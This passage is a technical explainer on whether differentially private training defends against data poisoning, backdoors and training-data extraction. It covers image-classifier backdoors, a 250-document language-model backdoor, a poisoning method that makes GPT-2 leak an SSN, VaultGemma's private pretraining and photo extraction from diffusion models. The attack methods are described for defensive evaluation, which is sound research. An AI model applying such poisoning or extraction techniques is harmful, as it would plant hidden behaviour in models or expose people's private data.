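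The results were also mixed for attacks that try to make a model worse overall. Hong and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell dresses from coats and added mislabelled pictures equal to 40% of the clean data. The model's accuracy fell by 2.8% without a defence and by 1.1% with clipping at a C of 4, and adding noise did not help further. A stronger attack by Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues reduced the undefended model's accuracy by 17.8%, and clipping at a C of 2 increased the drop to 21.7%. That attack added 4,320 pictures, of which 3,970 were copies of the same coat. A person or a simple check for duplicates would notice this, so the result is weak evidence about realistic attacks.

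### Comparing with a model trained without privacy

Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* that privacy itself is not a defence. They point out that a developer deciding whether to use private training needs to compare it with ordinary training. Ma and colleagues' bound instead compares private training on poisoned data with private training on clean data, and the results can be almost the same because both are poor.

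Their measure of vulnerability uses the model's loss on the one test example that the attacker wants it to get wrong:

vulnerability = (private, poisoned − ordinary, clean) / (ordinary, poisoned − ordinary, clean).

A vulnerability of 0 means that private training on poisoned data does as well as ordinary training on clean data, and a vulnerability of 1 means that private training doesn't help. If the losses are 0.1 for ordinary training on clean data, 0.5 for ordinary training on poisoned data and 0.3 for private training on poisoned data, the vulnerability is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 0.5. A second measure, "friendly fire", is the harm that the defence itself does to ordinary examples.

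To isolate the effect of privacy, Oprea and Jagielski used objective perturbation instead of DP-SGD. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimises and doesn't clip anything. They trained a model to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and the attacker replaced five training examples with mislabelled copies of the target. The table gives the median over 100 targets. Friendly fire here is the chance that private training on clean data raises the loss on an example by more than 0.1.

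| ε | Accuracy | Vulnerability | Friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 | 37% |
| 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 | 19% |

Stricter privacy made the model more vulnerable by this measure, although it strengthens Ma and colleagues' bound. The figures mainly show that the noise did more damage than the attack. A vulnerability of 27 doesn't mean that the poison worked 27 times better. Five changed examples do little harm in a dataset of this size, so the denominator is small. If poisoning raised the loss by 0.01 and private training raised it by 0.27, the result would be 27 even if the poison had no effect on the private model.

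Poisoning and private training also tended to harm the same examples. The more an example's error rose under poisoning, the less often private models classified it correctly, with a correlation of −0.83 on the digits and −0.96 on an artificial dataset. Examples unlike most others in their class depend on a few training records, which noise or poison can easily outweigh.

Oprea and Jagielski then tried clipping without noise. At the best setting, a C of 0.2, accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 95.7% without clipping. Median vulnerability fell to 0.24, but the clipped model was more robust than the unclipped one for only 60% of the targets. With a C of 0.05, accuracy fell to 88.0% and median vulnerability rose to 5.67. Clipping harmed far fewer ordinary examples than objective perturbation did.

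### Backdoors that fail where the bound is empty

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They put a 4 × 4 patch on half the training pictures of one class and relabelled those pictures as another class. On CIFAR-10, where they retrained only the last layers of an existing network, an undefended model was 91.2% accurate and the backdoor worked 98.1% of the time.

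With DP-SGD, more noise lowered both attack success and accuracy. The accuracy lost for a given fall in attack success depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. The effect of the clipping length changed direction depending on the learning rate, so a defender who doesn't know the attack would struggle to choose the best setting.

They also tested PATE, in which "teacher" models trained on separate slices of the data vote on labels for a "student" model, with noise added to the votes for privacy. Two other methods, ALIBI and LP-2ST, protect only the training labels, by randomising them. This weakens the link between a trigger and the attacker's label.

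In one comparison, Razmi and colleagues put the patch on only 10% of the class and looked for the largest ε at which each method kept attack success at or below 1%.

| Method | ε | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% | 140 seconds |
| PATE | No guarantee | 85.0% | 220 seconds |
| ALIBI | 2, labels only | 89.5% | 59 seconds |
| LP-2ST | 0.9, labels only | 79.9% | 58 seconds |

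With 500 poisoned pictures, which is ten per cent of a CIFAR-10 class, and an ε of 2, group privacy allows the attacker's success to rise by a factor of e^1000. That is effectively no limit, yet the backdoor almost never worked. Razmi and colleagues describe their results as compatible with Ma and colleagues' bound, but with this many poisoned pictures any result would have been.

Ma and colleagues had noticed a similar gap in their experiments. Their attacks worked once they could change enough records, but fell short of what the theory allowed. They suggest that differential privacy may protect better than the bound implies. The bound has to hold for the worst possible dataset and attack, and real ones may be far milder, so a model may be safe even when the bound guarantees nothing. But stronger attacks than theirs may exist, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe.

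The best result in the study came from PATE without noise, which offers no privacy. Because each teacher is trained on only part of the data, many teachers learn the backdoor poorly, and the student can ignore any picture on which too few teachers agree. Deep Partition Aggregation uses the same principle.

### Clipping, noise or slower learning

Researchers have not settled which part of DP-SGD, the clipping or the noise, weakens poison. Hong and colleagues' results with a single poison favour clipping, and so do Oprea and Jagielski's. But Oprea and Jagielski tested noise only in objective perturbation, which adds it once, whereas DP-SGD adds fresh noise at every step, so the effects could differ. Hong and colleagues also found that noise was necessary against several poisons, and Razmi and colleagues found that it reduced backdoor success.

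Slower learning could explain some of these results. If every gradient is longer than C, halving C halves every step, as halving the learning rate would. Strong noise also keeps a model from fitting its training data closely. Souly and colleagues used no clipping or noise, yet they needed far more poison at a lower learning rate. If a defence makes a model learn everything less well, the model will also learn the poison less well, and some of the large accuracy losses in Hong and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this.

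Slower learning can't fully explain why clipping helps. In the test with mislabelled dresses and coats, Hong and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its step size to the typical gradient and so cancels most of the effect of shortening all gradients equally. Clipping still helped, presumably because it shortened the longest gradients more than the others. Slow learning can even favour the attacker. Razmi and colleagues found that backdoor attacks succeeded at a high rate with a low learning rate, heavy noise and a small C. They suspect that the model could hardly learn the normal pictures but still picked up the striking, repeated patch. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare clipped and unclipped models that have learned the clean data equally well.

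Stronger attacks might also lead to different results. None of these studies used poison designed to get past clipping, like the poison Jagielski and colleagues made for their privacy audits. But those audits only required telling training runs apart, so they don't show that an attacker could use such poison to make a model give a chosen answer.

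## VaultGemma and the cost of private training

The attacks on DP-SGD described so far mostly targeted small classifiers. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. Its training data was the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles that Google had used for Gemma 2, which was trained without differential privacy. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy guarantee with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

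Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence can contain part of a document or several documents. It also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. For a sequence that appears seven times, group privacy raises ε from 2 to 14, which raises the allowed factor from 7.4 to about 1.2 million.

Even so, an ε of 2 is a useful guarantee for a secret that appears in only one training sequence. A model that never saw a particular nine-digit number has about a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it. Training on that one sequence can raise the chance to at most 7.5 in a billion. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in the announcement *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially doesn't know a fact found in a single sequence but can learn one that recurs in many.

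To test for memorisation, the developers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They counted a continuation as memorised if it was identical or differed by no more than 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some text, but they found none in VaultGemma. If the samples were independent, finding no cases in a million means the true rate is probably below three in a million. The test detects only near-verbatim continuations of training text, so it wouldn't reveal a fact the model could state in other words.

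### How it compares with ordinary models

*VaultGemma* compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
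| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That is fair on these benchmarks, although some of the scores are close to what a model could get without understanding the questions. Always answering "yes" on BoolQ gives about 62%. On ARC-C, a set of harder science questions with mostly four options each, VaultGemma scored 26.5% and Gemma 3 scored 38.3%. (The report gives GPT-2 39.8% on ARC-C, which is so far out of line with its other results that it may be a mistake.)

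Private training explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. A better comparison would be a model trained on VaultGemma's data with the same settings but no clipping or noise. One would still expect private training to cause a large gap in general knowledge, since many trivia answers appear in only a few places in the training data.

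### Why noise calls for large batches and small models

Because DP-SGD's noise doesn't grow with the batch, dividing by a larger batch size leaves less noise in the average gradient. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, call the result the noise-batch ratio. With a clipping length of 1, it is

noise-batch ratio = σ/b,

where σ is the noise level and b the batch size.

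VaultGemma had a σ of 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences, so the ratio of σ to batch size was about 0.0000012. Training added noise of that size to the gradient for each of a billion parameters, so the noise had a total length of about 0.0000012 × √1,000,000,000, or 0.04. The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, the noise would have been about 19 long, or at least 19 times the length of the average gradient.

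The calculation also suggests one disadvantage of a large model. Noise goes into every parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of their number, and a model 100 times larger gets noise ten times as long. But the main reason for choosing a smaller model is the cost of computation, which is roughly

6 × M × b × S × T

arithmetic operations for a model with M parameters trained for T steps on batches of b sequences, each S tokens long. For a fixed amount of computation, doubling the batch means halving the model, the sequence length or the number of steps. Ordinary training can use modest batches and more steps with little loss, up to a point. Private training can't, because small batches leave too much noise in each step. Google cut VaultGemma's sequences to 1,024 tokens partly to free computation for larger batches.

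McKenna and colleagues measured these trade-offs with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained versions with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, then used the results to predict the error for other combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps. With 10^22 operations of training, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one. For an ε between 1 and 10, a good private model needed 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter, instead of the usual 20.

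VaultGemma fits this pattern. It processed about 53 trillion tokens in 100,000 steps, which is about four passes over its data and 53,000 tokens per parameter. Developers often exceed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter for small ordinary models too, but seldom by this much. VaultGemma's final error was within 1% of the prediction from a refined version of the scaling laws, so the method seems to work beyond the BERT models.

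More computation eventually stops helping. McKenna and colleagues found that with 100 million training records and an ε of 1, a model of 114 million parameters trained with about 10^20 operations was already close to the best possible. To improve further, a developer needs more records or weaker privacy. With a fixed dataset, larger batches use each record more often, so σ has to rise to keep ε the same.

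Choosing a weak guarantee doesn't avoid the drawbacks of private training either. McKenna and colleagues say an ε of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against someone finding out whether a record was in the data. Yet even at that setting, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the one for an ε of 1 than like the one for ordinary training.

According to Google's *vaultgemma 1b* model card, VaultGemma was the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy when it was released. No larger one seems to have appeared since. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale, then turned to fine-tuning models privately on companies' own data. Private fine-tuning takes much less compute than private pretraining, but the *VaultGemma* report warned that it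 can create a false sense of security because the pretraining data stays unprotected. Similarly, private fine-tuning can weaken poison in a customer's dataset, but it does not bound the influence of poison already in the base model.

### 250 documents in a privately trained model

The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant their gibberish backdoor contain about 420,000 tokens, enough to fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. They would affect more sequences if they were scattered through the corpus, because a document of average length, 1,680 tokens, can't fit into one. If all 250 were that length, they would affect at least 500 sequences, or at least 3,500 if the sampling repeated each document seven times.

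With 410 poisoned sequences and an ε of 2, the group bound allows the probability of the attacker's behaviour to rise by a factor of e^820, a 357-digit number. With 13 or more poisoned sequences, the bound's δ term exceeds 1 and the guarantee rules nothing out. In the earlier example of a wrong answer with a 5% chance, an ε of 2 covered only one poisoned record, and covering 410 would require an ε below about 0.0056. An analysis using the whole privacy profile would probably extend VaultGemma's guarantee to a few dozen sequences, but certifying that would require pretraining many models and combining their outputs by vote.

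VaultGemma's settings show why noise hides one poisoned sequence much more easily than many. Each sequence entered about four of the 100,000 batches, and its clipped gradient could push the sum by at most 1 each time, or 4 in total. Over the same 100,000 steps, the noise in any one direction would typically add up to 0.614 × √100,000, or about 194, which easily hides a push of 4. But 410 poisoned sequences would enter the batches about 1,670 times in total. If all their gradients pointed the same way, they could add up to about 1,670, far more than the noise.

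Real gradients wouldn't align so closely, and the model changes throughout training, so this doesn't show that the attack would work. Razmi and colleagues' backdoors in image classifiers almost never worked at an ε of 2, even though the formal bound was equally useless there. Google reports no poisoning tests on VaultGemma. A direct test could use much smaller models, since Souly and colleagues' attack worked on a model with 600 million parameters.

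### Poisoning a model to make it leak

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning could make a privately trained language model reveal somebody else's secret, such as a social security number in a record the attacker has never seen.

The attacker knows how the record begins, for example "SSN number for Alice is", and adds 100 records with the same beginning and random wrong numbers. In the strongest version, the attacker also controls the training software and makes it raise the model's loss on those wrong numbers. Ordinary training on Alice's real record then lowers the loss on the true number, leaving it in a narrow dip surrounded by high loss. In GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, this attack raised the probability of the true number from 0.07 to 0.92.

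Another version requires only poisoned data. The attacker uses gradient matching, the technique from the image attacks described earlier, to choose a few tokens to put before each wrong number. Ordinary training on the record then has nearly the same effect as raising its loss. In a test on one secret, the probability rose from 0.003 to 0.44. Using 500 or 1,000 poisoned records per secret worked less well than using 100.

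When Al Mamun and colleagues trained the poisoned model with DP-SGD, it never produced the secret. They then looked for the dip directly. Their probe takes a list of candidate numbers, measures the model's loss on each, and measures the average loss on slightly altered versions of it. The score is

(average loss on the altered versions − loss on the candidate) / loss on the candidate.

A candidate scores 2 if its loss is 2 and its altered versions' losses average 6, and about 0 if its loss is about the same as theirs. The attacker ranks the candidates by score and expects to find the secret near the top. The table shows the results for one secret in the poisoned GPT-2 Small. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the secret's score exceeded the decoys' average.

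| ε | Noise level σ | Model's loss on new text | Secret's z-score | Secret's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50 |
| Infinite | 0.01 | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5 |
| Infinite | 0.001 | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| Infinite | 0.0001 | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

The table doesn't support Al Mamun and colleagues' conclusion that DP-SGD "as currently deployed" doesn't protect against this attack. The secret came first only where ε was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to break. VaultGemma's σ was about 6,000 times the value in the table's last row.

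At an ε of 10, there is very little evidence of a leak. The secret scored below the decoys' average. The paper doesn't give the number of candidates, but if the scores were roughly normally distributed, about three-quarters of the candidates ranked above the secret. In that case, the secret could only have ranked in the top 100 if there were at most about 135 candidates, most of which would also have ranked there.

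The paper also wrongly argues that differential privacy limits a record's influence on the parameters but not on the shape of the loss around that record. The definition covers every possible set of trained models, including the set of models whose loss dips at Alice's number. It also covers anything an attacker computes from the model. The guarantee for Alice's record holds whatever the other records contain, so poisoning them can't cancel it.

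A guarantee can still be too weak to help. If the secret is equally likely to be any of m candidates, the chance that an attacker ranks it first is at most e^ε/m + δ. With 1,000 candidates and a negligible δ, this limit is 0.7% for an ε of 2 but above 100% for an ε of 10. If the candidates are all one billion nine-digit numbers, an ε of 10 limits the chance to about 0.002%. An ε of 500 gives no useful limit in either case.

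Al Mamun and colleagues are right that the private models in this experiment were poor. The loss on new text was 4.81 at an ε of 10, compared with 0.71 with almost no noise. But their GPT-2 experiments generally used batches of 64, and if the private runs also used batches that small, the scaling laws would predict a bad result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a private model has to be useless to resist the attack.

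### Image generators that reproduce photographs

Image generators can reproduce pictures from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered pictures from Stable Diffusion, including portraits of real people and company logos, according to the survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025). They took captions of pictures that appeared many times in the training data and generated hundreds of images from each caption. A generator normally produces a different image each time, so near-identical results from one caption suggest that the model has memorised a training picture. They found only about a hundred near-copies from 350,000 captions.

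The researchers also recovered 1,280 images from diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that this attack needed a searchable copy of the training set and several models trained on different parts of it. An outsider looking for a private photograph would not have either.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces this kind of leakage but doesn't end it. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4 with far less computation than earlier attacks, and found that even systems trained on deduplicated data sometimes reproduced an image largely intact.

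Models fine-tuned on a few pictures of one person can also leak their training images. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method for recovering these images from fine-tuned models that people share online. Someone who shares a model for making deepfakes of a person may therefore also expose the photographs used to train it.

### The quality of private image generators

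Differentially private training limits such leaks but lowers image quality somewhat. FID scores (lower is better) are comparable only between tests on the same kind of pictures. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) collects results at an ε of 10. On CIFAR-10, a diffusion model trained only on the private pictures had an FID of 97.7. DP-Diffusion and DP-LDM, which were trained on public pictures and then fine-tuned privately, reached 9.8 and 8.4. Good diffusion models without privacy reach about 2. On small pictures of celebrities' faces, DP-LDM had an FID of 14.3.

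The paper's own method uses the private images in only a short part of the image generation process and leaves the rest to a model trained on public images. In one setting, it had an FID of 30.4 with an ε of at most 0.3. This privacy guarantee is much stricter than an ε of 10, but the images are clearly worse.

*From Easy to Hard++* (2026) isolates the effect of the noise more cleanly because it compares the same method, FETA-Pro, with and without noise. With noise at an ε of 10, FID on four datasets was 2.5, 11.6, 20.0 and 20.3. Without noise, it was 1.1, 5.7, 7.0 and 6.6, so private training made FID about two to three times as high. But classifiers trained on the privately generated pictures were only 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate than those trained on pictures generated without noise. Private generators may be good enough to produce training data for other software even when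 people would notice that the pictures are worse.

Stricter privacy is possible when there is more data and only part of each picture needs protecting. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) trained generators with an ε of 0.5 on 3 million bedroom scenes. An ordinary private model produced pictures with severely distorted colours. A version that treated blurred copies of the pictures as public, and protected only the remaining detail, produced sharp images with an FID of 42.4, compared with 26.5 without privacy. This method would suit a hospital that wants to hide fine details in its scans, but would be less suitable for a person who doesn't want a recognisable outline of their face in the data.

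Most of these tests are far from the generators people now use. *StraightDP* (2026) privately trains a rectified-flow transformer, the kind of network used in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, but its main experiments use tiny images of handwritten digits. *DP-SAPF* (2026) gets closer by fine-tuning versions of Stable Diffusion on celebrity photographs at their original resolution, whereas some earlier work shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. Its privacy guarantee covers only those photographs and not Stable Diffusion's original training pictures, from which Carlini and colleagues extracted images.

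### What this offers someone afraid of deepfakes

An image generator trained with differential privacy from the start would be less likely to reproduce a photograph of someone in its training data. With an ε of 10, including a photograph can make the generator up to about 22,000 times more likely to produce it. That can still be enough protection, because the chance of generating a particular photograph by accident is so small. The protection is weaker for a person's general appearance. Fifty photographs of the same person have a combined ε of 500, and the generator may learn the face from their common features.

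None of this protects a person whose photograph someone supplies later, as Grok's users did.
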